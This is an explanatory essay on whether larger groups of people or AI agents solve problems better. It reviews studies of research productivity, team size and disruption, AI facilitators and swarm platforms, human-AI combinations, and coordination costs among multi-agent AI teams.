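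Accumulated knowledge also lets people solve problems that their ancestors could not, or that only the greatest of them could. Archimedes needed great ingenuity to find the area under a parabola, while a student who has learned calculus can do it in a minute without being a greater mathematician. Even Einstein, the standard example of a solitary genius, depended on many earlier people, including Bernhard Riemann, who in the 1850s developed geometry that Einstein used.

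Accumulated knowledge is the strongest argument for the many, because groups can build up more of it than a single mind can in one lifetime. But this takes decades and works mostly for knowledge that people can write down, check and teach. A group that has to solve an indivisible problem by next month can use only what is already known, so Yudkowsky's limit probably holds there, except that members can catch some of one another's errors. Inherited knowledge also gives a group no advantage over a rival who has read the same books. In Kasparov's game against the World, both sides could look up openings in a chess library.

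## What adding researchers has done for science

Science is the largest long-running test of what happens when more people work on problems, and it is where a group should gain most from accumulated knowledge. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, puts the increase in papers at about 16-fold in most disciplines over fifty years. The test has no control group, so nobody knows what a smaller scientific community would have discovered in the same years.

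### Research productivity

Economists compare the results of research with the effort behind them:

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

Output can be anything that research improves, such as crop yields or the density of transistors on a chip. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, so a laboratory that buys a machine instead of hiring someone still counts as having added researchers.

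Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research productivity was falling sharply in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

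These figures depend on measuring growth in percentages. Chip density that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one at the end of that period adds about 58,000 times as much density per year, in absolute terms, as one at the start. Percentages make sense for studying economic growth, but a fall in research productivity measured this way doesn't mean that researchers achieve less than their predecessors.

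Trends in research productivity depend on how it is measured. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that the numbers of researchers and papers have grown together, so papers per researcher have stayed roughly flat, while breakthroughs per researcher have fallen. It also notes that the original Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, whereas sequencing a genome for research now costs less than $500. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together, and says that economists still dispute whether productivity has declined.

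### Which losses come from having more people

The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign "that collective intelligence doesn’t really scale". That follows only if the returns diminish because there are more scientists. One way to separate the possible causes is to imagine an immortal scientist working through the same problems alone.

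A researcher working alone would slow down too, because she would solve the easy problems first and have only harder ones left. This is probably the most obvious reason research productivity falls, and it has nothing to do with coordination.

Each generation of scientists has to learn again what earlier ones knew. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Someone who retires at 65 and trains until 30 instead of 25 loses an eighth of their research career. A small scientific community would have this problem too. It becomes a coordination cost only when specialists have to form teams to do what one broadly educated person could once do alone.

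The immortal scientist would also never unknowingly repeat a colleague's work or miss a discovery because too many papers came out that year. Duplication and crowding are the losses that grow with the number of people.

Some duplication is useful. In 1953 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey published a structure for DNA with three strands. James Watson and Francis Crick, who were working on the same question, published the correct one, with two strands, that same year. If a planner had assigned the problem to Pauling alone to avoid duplication, biologists might have waited longer for the correct structure.

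### The exponent for duplication

Growth economists often put these effects into one equation:

growth rate of knowledge = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*S* is the effective number of researchers, *A* is the level of knowledge, and α is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. λ measures how much extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

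Some overlap is likely even if everyone works hard. If 50 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising questions at random, they cover about 40 of them. A hundred researchers cover about 63, which is 60% more. They would cover more if they knew what everyone else was working on, but finding out takes time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the size of this effect is hard to estimate. It conservatively suggests that 100 times the research effort in one year would make progress about 30 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.74. Doubling the number of researchers would then increase progress by 67%, with each researcher contributing about 16% less than before. The 67% gain is close to the gain from doubling a team in the large study of open-source software, though this may be a coincidence.

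The exponent also gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in productivity per researcher behind Moore's law came from adding researchers. With 18 times as many researchers and a λ of 0.74, each would be about half as productive simply because there were more of them. The remaining loss, a factor of about 8.5, would have to come from harder problems and other causes that do not depend on the number of researchers.

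*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent effect of numbers comes from a decline in researchers' average ability rather than from duplication. The most able people tend to go into research first, so a larger profession has to recruit less able people. If adjusting for ability halves the shortfall in the exponent, λ would be 0.87 for extra researchers as able as the existing ones, and doubling their number would add 83%. But a country that expands its universities has to hire the people it has, so the lower, unadjusted λ is the better guide to the effect of adding human researchers.

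Two episodes cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* come closer to an experiment, because countries gained researchers for political reasons. After Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany, American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists, mainly because the émigrés drew more people into those fields. When Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States after 1992, American mathematicians with overlapping interests published less. The Soviet mathematicians' work made up for the decline, but there was no evidence that total output grew much. The results may differ because mathematicians were competing for a limited number of university posts, whereas the chemists brought knowledge that few Americans had.

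### Small teams and large ones

Science has grown partly by adding people to each project. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products to see whether larger teams do a different kind of work. They used the disruption index, which looks at how later papers cite a given paper:

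disruption = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later papers tend to cite the new work without citing the work it was based on. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.96.

An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that the disruption of papers fell by 70% as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Larger teams drew on recent, popular work, while smaller ones used older, less popular ideas and waited longer for recognition.

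Part of the link between small teams and originality reflects the kind of work each team does, since some projects, such as building a particle accelerator, need many people. When Wu and his co-workers compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. A preference among original people for working alone therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the same person may choose a small team for a speculative idea and a large one for a safe project, so the comparison doesn't show that removing members would make a team more original.

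Research with a low score can still succeed. The paper's examples of work that develops existing ideas include the experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. That experiment won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize.

### Is the index measuring disruption?

The main technical objection is that a longer reference list can lower a paper's score without any change in the paper's influence. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, six of them without citing any of its references, and 90 others cite only its references. Its score is (6 − 4)/100, or 0.02. Now suppose the paper had also cited a few well-known works. Two of the six papers cite one of these too, and another 100 papers cite only the added works. The score becomes (4 − 6)/200, or −0.01.

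Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, traced a bias in the index to the growth of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, so the bias penalises them. After adjusting for such differences, the study found that team size had a positive effect on disruption. In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced the positive effect but attributed it to counting only five years of citations, which is too short for slow-starting work by small teams. When they kept the same adjustments but counted citations over ten years or more, the effect became negative again.

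Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reopened the question with 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until all team sizes had similar reference lists, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty, so a short citation window can't explain the result. But deleting references also changes which earlier works count as a paper's predecessors. Huang and Xie present the exercise as a check on the measure, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption.

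They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The index rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on six collections of papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize papers. It ranked these above ordinary papers 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the standard index.

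This test is less decisive than it looks because the new index gives higher scores to papers with more citations. For example, if two papers each share a tenth of their own citations with a reference that has 100 citations, a paper with 20 citations scores 0.14 and one with 500 scores 0.73. Papers by large teams tend to have many citations, and so do prize-winning papers, whether or not they displaced earlier work. The teams behind Nobel Prizes averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the committee also rewards work that develops older ideas, as Ketterle's prize shows.

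Some expert opinion also supports the original index. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) describe a survey in which 20 scholars nominated disruptive and developing papers, and the index mostly matched their judgments. But they argue that the index measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, not how innovative it is in absolute terms. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the whole family of indices because people cite papers for many social reasons. The finding that small teams are more disruptive is therefore no longer safe to rely on, but neither is the opposite claim.

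### Whether science is becoming less disruptive

Researchers also dispute whether science has become less disruptive over time. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that databases often omit the references of older papers. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruption score once it is cited, which makes older work look more disruptive than it was.

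*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. According to VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, almost the entire decline disappears after correction, although in the title of their published comment the critics claim only that such errors "can partially drive" it. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had already applied the critics' statistical model to their original data and still found a large decline. They also showed that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research. That fifth included obituaries, reviews and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which normally cite nothing.

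The reply seems stronger on the narrow question of missing references, but it doesn't remove the other problem, that reference lists have grown longer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies that mostly point to a decline, some of which use texts or products instead of citations.

In judging the effect of adding researchers, the total number of disruptive papers matters more than their share. If the number of papers grows tenfold while the share that are disruptive falls from 5% to 1%, the number of disruptive papers doubles. Something similar may have happened with inventions. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980.

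### Crowded fields

More papers help only if other researchers notice them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to works that are already well known, and the list of most-cited papers changes little. Researchers struggle to get a new paper published, read or cited unless it refers to these works.

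In Chu and Evans's explanation, as described in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), overloaded readers judge new papers by how they relate to familiar ones, while new ideas compete for attention and drown one another out. Suppose two researchers each read 200 papers a year, chosen at random from their field. If the field publishes 1,000, they will have read about 40 of the same papers. If it publishes 100,000, they will usually have read none in common, and may be able to discuss only the older classics. A good idea can then fail to spread even though hundreds of people would have understood it.

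This is a pure coordination cost, since each researcher may be working as well as ever. But Chu and Evans acknowledge in their *Supplementary Information* that they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one, and grow because of it. In that case, agreement on a canon would explain the field's size rather than result from it.

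### Work that needs thousands

Some discoveries require large groups. Two collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and each had about 3,000 members. The work suited a large group because engineers could build and test many parts of each detector separately and everyone could use the same data. Such projects are rare, however, and 95% of science and engineering papers have ten authors or fewer, according to Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*.

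Cummings reviewed studies of scientific teams and found that larger teams reported more coordination problems, including fewer meetings and more misunderstandings, but produced more papers, patents and citations. He found no study with strong causal evidence. The databases contain only teams that published something, and a paper with five authors may have involved nine people at different times. Author lists can also include people who contributed little. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) suggests that this practice, known as gift authorship, may partly explain why output per author has fallen as the lists have grown.

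Producing more than a smaller team is also a weak test of whether a large team is worth funding. Cummings imagines a funding agency with $1.5 million left, enough for one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. The large team would be justified only if it outperformed the three small ones combined. He recommends that agencies run experiments on how they evaluate team size, which would be more informative than another analysis of published papers.

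### Ten times as many researchers

In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, not as researchers are added. A larger research community therefore works through the same sequence of increasingly hard problems sooner. Keeping Moore's law at a constant pace took an 18-fold increase in research effort because the problems had become harder. This doesn't imply that a tenfold larger effort would barely speed up progress.

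With a λ of 0.74, ten times as many researchers would progress about 5.5 times as fast. In 18 years they would get as far as the present number would in a century. If λ were 0.5, it would take them 32 years. Growth would jump at first and then fade as they used up the easier ideas, unless the number of researchers kept rising.

This is a large benefit, but the calculation extends an uncertain exponent far beyond ordinary changes in the number of researchers. It also assumes that laboratories, instruments and funding grow along with the staff. *Below the Surface* notes that in some fields the number of researchers has grown much faster than funding, which has led to extreme competition. If all the newcomers joined existing fields and published at the usual rate, each field would also have ten times as many papers competing for readers' attention. The experience with the émigré chemists suggests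 that the newcomers would add more by opening up subjects where few people work now, though somebody would first have to recognise which ones were worth pursuing.

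## Judging tools that claim to lower coordination costs

Crowded scientific fields slow down partly because nobody can read everything, and software might ease that problem. Members of any group also spend time finding out who knows what, exchanging views and reaching a decision. A tool that saves time on one of these tasks may not save any on the others. For example, automatic translation helps an international team exchange views, but it doesn't help an engineer in Lyon find out that a colleague in Osaka has already solved her problem.

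In *AI for collective intelligence*, Riedl and De Cremer (2025) argue that AI can strengthen a group's memory, attention and reasoning, the three abilities that Kommol, Riedl and Woolley found underlying their general factor. A searchable record of past projects could support memory, a program that flags urgent messages could support attention, and a summary of the arguments for each option could support reasoning. The article is an editorial about emerging work, so it gives reasons to expect gains but doesn't estimate their size.

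### Finding out who knows what

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to test whether groups draw on what their members know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes how these tasks distribute the facts about several options among the members. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the first candidate's four strengths, but each knows a different two of the second candidate's six. Everyone prefers the first candidate by four strengths to two, so a vote gives the wrong answer. The group can discover that the second candidate is better only if they pool what they know.

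In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three did a hiring task of this kind, some of them with a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, as facilitator. Groups agreed on the right candidate 32.6% of the time without the facilitator and 56.5% with it. The facilitator was not given the candidates' ratings or the answer, so it must have helped people use what they already knew.

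This is one of the better results for such tools because the task had a correct answer. It needs repeating, since earlier research found that AI facilitators get groups to share more information without reliably making them more accurate. More than four in ten of the groups with a facilitator still failed. A shared table of all the ratings might have worked better, but members of real committees often don't know which facts matter, or may not be free to share them.

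### Linking many small conversations

Conversational swarm intelligence is a method that lets hundreds of people discuss a question at once. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, presents it as a possible route to superintelligent groups. Rosenberg founded and runs Unanimous AI, which sells the method and took part in the experiments described here.

Rosenberg starts from research suggesting that conversation works best among four to seven people. In an hour, each person in a room of five can speak for 12 minutes, compared with 36 seconds in a meeting of 100. The company's platform, Thinkscape, therefore splits a large group into small chat rooms that all discuss the same question at once. An AI agent in each room picks out the main points and passes them to the agents in other rooms. Those agents raise the points as ordinary remarks, which the people there can adopt, improve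 or reject. Points that win support keep spreading until the whole group settles on an answer. The agents are supposed to pass on only what people have said.

The method saves time because the agents leave out most of the discussion. If 47 rooms talk for an hour, each room hears only a few remarks from the other 46 hours of conversation. Managers make a similar selection when they condense reports for their superiors. According to an article by Rosenberg in Big Think, the software selects points that are likely to challenge the people in a room. This may prevent them from agreeing too early, but it also gives the software some influence over what the group concludes.

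The main results come from Rosenberg's chapter, the Big Think article and a guest post he wrote for VentureBeat:

| Task | People per group | Comparison | Connected rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting gumballs in a jar | 240 | 25% error for the average of separate answers | 12% error |
| IQ test questions | 35 | IQ of 100 for the median member, 115 for combined separate answers | IQ of 128 |
| Fantasy baseball over ten weeks | 25 | 50th percentile for the average member | 73rd percentile |
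| Predicting 50 basketball games against the spread | 25 | 55% correct for the prediction market Polymarket | 62% correct |

The gumball result comes from one group of 240 people and one jar of 659 gumballs. The group missed by 82 in connected rooms, compared with 163 for the average of its survey answers. One group could do that much better by luck. The same people gave both sets of answers, so thinking about the jar twice may also have helped. The median survey answer would have been a fairer comparison than the mean, which is sensitive to wild guesses.

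An IQ of 128 is at the 97th percentile for individuals, but it is less remarkable for a group of 35. The highest score among 35 people drawn at random from a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 is about 132 on average. Rosenberg writes in Big Think that the groups consistently outperformed every one of their members. That would be surprising, because a random group of 35 has only about a one-in-three chance of including nobody who scores 128 or more. The chance of this happening in four groups in a row is about 1%. The claim could still be true if the participants varied less than the general population, but then the best members' scores would be more informative than the median.

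The sports results are weaker evidence. An accuracy of 62% over 50 games is 31 correct predictions, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The lead over Polymarket was three or four games. In the baseball contest, every room also had an AI agent that supplied player statistics, so some of the improvement may have come from the statistics rather than the discussion.

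Groups of 75 also brainstormed in connected rooms and in a single chat room, and a significant majority found the connected rooms more productive. But such impressions are unreliable, and a 75-person chat room is a weak baseline, easier to beat than a nominal group would have been.

### What would establish "collective superintelligence"

Rosenberg uses "collective superintelligence" for groups that solve problems better than any of their participants, human or AI. Bostrom's standard is much higher, and no group could meet it by estimating the number of gumballs in a jar or picking baseball players.

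Testing even Rosenberg's lower standard requires a better experiment, preferably run by researchers with no stake in the product. They could randomly assign many groups to connected rooms, to identical rooms without the agents, or to separate work that the researchers combine afterwards. Comparing the rooms with and without agents would show what the agents contribute. The researchers should also compare each group with its member who did best on earlier tasks, and with the strongest available AI model working alone.

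Showing that the advantage grows with size would require repeating the experiment with perhaps 35, 350 and 3,500 people. Thinkscape handles up to 400 at once, so the claim that the method works at "potentially unlimited" scale is an extrapolation. A group that passed all these tests could then compete with established organisations at work such as designing a medicine or planning a city's transport. It would meet Bostrom's definition only if it outperformed them by a wide margin in many such fields.

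### Breaks from contact

Making it easier to exchange views helps only if people benefit from exchanging more of them. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested a remedy that reduces contact and needs no AI. People in groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw their partners' routes every round, every third round or never.

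Groups in constant contact found the best route in 33.3% of trials, compared with 48.3% for groups that had breaks and 44.1% for groups with no contact. People in constant contact copied one another and explored less. Their groups tried 21.4 different routes on average, compared with 27.5 with breaks and 30.5 with no contact. After a break, people had new routes to show one another, and even the person in the lead could borrow a good stretch from a route that was worse overall.

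The people with no contact formed a nominal group, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the groups with breaks. The breaks therefore improved the average route while keeping the nominal group's chance of finding the best one. Bernstein and his colleagues then let people reload their own best route with a click. This raised the average quality but discouraged exploration, and groups in all three conditions found the best route in about 39% of trials.

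A team can apply this by changing its calendar, for instance by having people work separately for two days and then compare drafts. The researchers don't expect breaks to help with tasks that need no exploration. Each trial lasted about 14 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long a department's breaks should be.

### AI that drafts a common statement

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help people reach agreement. Its developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and returns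 the most popular statements. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism to write a new version.

The study's 5,734 participants modestly preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the system's developers, reports that the AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. The groups were also less divided after the process than before.

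These groups had at most five members, who never spoke to one another directly. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters, but they have not shown that this works. They warn that statements for very large groups might be bland, and that it is hard to check whether the AI has invented some of the opinions. Reading 1,000 contributions of 100 words each to check would take about seven hours. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediation saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops.

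Another platform, PSi, has people discuss ideas in small groups and vote on them, and the most popular ideas go on to new groups. Its developers write in *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025) that all 67 million people in the United Kingdom could reach a decision this way in under two hours. The arithmetic is plausible, because ten rounds that each keep one idea in six would reduce 67 million ideas to about one. But nobody would see more than about 60 of the ideas, and an excellent one would disappear if its first group failed to recognise it. The developers' examples had only 600 and 1,390 participants.

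Later experiments give less reason to expect that AI will help groups agree. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, even though the larger of the two studies was designed to detect small effects. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed more inclusive, but they did not take part more equally with one.

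The facilitators also shifted the share of money allocated to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. If every room has the same AI model and that model is biased towards one option, it can push all the rooms towards that option, and an organiser who compares them will mistake the shared bias for independent agreement.

Even when AI brings people's opinions closer together, their decisions may not improve. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI's guidance before discussing it. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. But the Zurich experiment showed that opinions can converge without becoming more accurate. Volpe, a critic of the Habermas Machine, also objects that Habermas himself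 did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus.

### People and AI on the same task

AI can also contribute answers of its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

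The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one study, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, and Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

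Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes today's chatbots, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real.

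The new analysis revises one point, about dividing work between people and AI. The 2024 data included only three experiments that assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 data, combinations that divided the work did better, though this is only an association. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both analyses, the baseline has a slight advantage because it is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

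Averaging a person's estimate with an AI's can be less accurate than using the AI's alone. This happens, for example, when the person's typical error is twice the AI's, even if their errors are unrelated. In that case, giving the person a fifth of the weight makes the typical error about 11% lower than the AI's, but no weighting helps once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that combining judgments according to confidence also cannot help once the error correlation passes a threshold. Such correlations are likely in science, since people and AI may rely on the same papers and datasets, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

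These results may not hold for large groups of people and machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that much of the research on people and machines concerns one person with one system. They argue that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on how a group divides tasks and decides when to rely on the machine.

### Whether the result is still a human collective

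When a mixed group does well, its success may belong mostly to the people or mostly to the AI. One way to find out is to remove the people and measure the loss, then put them back and remove the AI. If *C* is the combined score, *H* the people's score without AI and *A* the AI's score without people, then:

loss without the people = *C* − *A*

loss without the AI = *C* − *H*

Removing the people from the bird task lowers the score by 17 percentage points and removing the AI lowers it by 9, so the people contributed more. On the hotel reviews, removing the AI lowers the score by 14 points, while removing the people raises it by 4. The loss without the people is larger whenever *H* is greater than *A*, so comparing the two losses only shows which side does better alone. The group does better than either side alone only if both losses are positive.

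A fair test of what the people contribute removes them and lets the AI attempt the whole task. Agents that carry messages between chat rooms would have no messages to carry, but an AI model could still answer the question itself. In the gumball experiment, ChatGPT's own estimate was off by 42%, compared with 12% for the connected rooms and 25% for averaged survey answers. Removing the people would therefore have increased the error more than going back to the survey, so by this test the group was a human collective with some help from AI. That conclusion applies to one jar and one early version of ChatGPT, and a newer model would need a new test.

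The result can also depend on what information the AI is given. In the hiring experiment, the facilitator had none of the participants' information, so without them it could only have guessed. An AI given all the candidates' ratings might have chosen correctly without any discussion. An organisation that already has all the relevant facts in one place should therefore test the AI with those facts before paying for a tool that helps people share them.

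## Comparing human collectives with AI

People and AI agents can form groups with the same structure, such as a manager with eight specialists, so the same questions apply to both: how fast, cheap and able the members are, how quickly the group can take on new ones, how much members can tell one another, and how often different members make the same mistake.

### What digital members can do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. For each advantage, the right-hand column of this table adds a cost of running a human group that the advantage could reduce.

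| Advantage | What it allows | Cost to human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Briefings and reports |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Waiting for colleagues |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind at once | Looking things up and asking specialists |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to another computer | Losing members to illness and old age |
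| Lossless copying | Duplicating an agent with everything it has learned | Recruiting and training |
| Shared experience | Learning directly from another agent's work | Teaching and handovers |

Copying matters most for a growing group because it removes the learning time behind Brooks's law. An AI agent's knowledge of a project is data that a developer can copy exactly, so the copy knows the project from the start and the original loses no time training it. In Brooks's example of a late project, two added copies could have started without a month's training. The five workers would then have finished in 1.8 months, just within the two months left, provided they could divide the work without delay.

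Copying an AI doesn't speed up work that has to happen in order. Two copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need to brief each other at first, but once they work on different parts of a project, each learns things the other doesn't know. A copy also inherits any misunderstanding the original had.

AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, who need hours to read a book. Copies of one model can also share what they learn during training without putting it into words, by averaging the changes to their internal settings. Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from communicating more slowly, because it forces them to form deep models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. Genewein and colleagues, who cite his argument, think it is unclear whether training on human text gives machines enough of the same ability.

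The cost of AI labour is also falling quickly. The DeepMind paper conservatively assumes that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Wages don't fall this quickly, so an employer with a constant budget could run four times as many agents each year as the year before, but employ only about the same number of people. This calculation assumes that the agents' ability stays constant, but more capable models may need much more computing power, and competition may force employers to use them.

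People still lead on many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Professionals still did better on almost three fifths of the projects, but their lead is shrinking fast. The index compares AI with one professional at a time, so it doesn't measure how AI would do against a team.

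### Coordination costs among AI agents

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave programming tasks to teams of AI agents that all ran on the same model, and recorded their messages and shared files. In one task, each agent knew only part of a specification. Teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5, and teams of eight sent 71.3. In another task, each agent was responsible for some of the steps in a calculation, and the number of messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92, which is close to the quadratic growth in a human team where everyone talks to everyone.

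Some of these teams were too big for their work. The specification had only four parts, so four of the eight agents in the largest teams had none. These four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Much of the early growth in messages came from introductions, since each new agent contacted all the others. On a longer calculation with sixteen steps, teams of four sent 21.4 messages, teams of eight sent 47.0 and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. Agents in the largest teams mostly wrote to the whole team instead of to individuals. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams no longer increases the number of messages.

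That conclusion is based on counting a message to the whole team as one message, however many agents read it. Teams of eight sent about 35 messages to individuals and 12 to everyone, while teams of sixteen sent about 12 to individuals and 34 to everyone. If every agent read everything addressed to it, the number of messages each had to read more than doubled, from about 15 to 33, although reading takes an AI agent little time.

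AI teams can also fail where one member's work depends on another's. Teams of two and teams of four agents each completed an eight-step calculation correctly in nine of ten runs. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed. Every team discussed rounding, but the agents responsible for the last two steps never agreed whether to round at each step or once at the end.

Hierarchies reduce these costs for AI as they do for people. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as an organisation. A lead agent, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, all of which run on the same model and communicate through a message board. New specialists start with a role and a description of it rather than a copy of the CEO's memory, so this design gives up part of the benefit of copying.

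Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each link between two agents takes 12% of their time, nine agents who all deal with one another would spend 96% of their time on coordination, while nine in a reporting tree would spend an average of 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the tree's figure. Zarov's team fitted both formulas to organisations of every size and found that only the tree formula fitted well.

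The agents developed some of this structure during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11%. Fewer organisations planned to divide the programming by component, and more gave the main code to one agent and had others test and review it. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, which he compared to a surgical team.

Adding agents also brought diminishing returns. Doubling the number of specialists added about 33% more lines of code, compared with 58% to 74% for doubling a team in human open-source projects. The gap may not be real. The AI figure counts the specialists but not the CEO, so even if output grew exactly in proportion to the whole organisation, doubling the specialists would add only about 66%. Many of the tasks also had a fixed target, which limited how much code there was to write. On open-ended tasks, doubling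 the specialists added about 58%.

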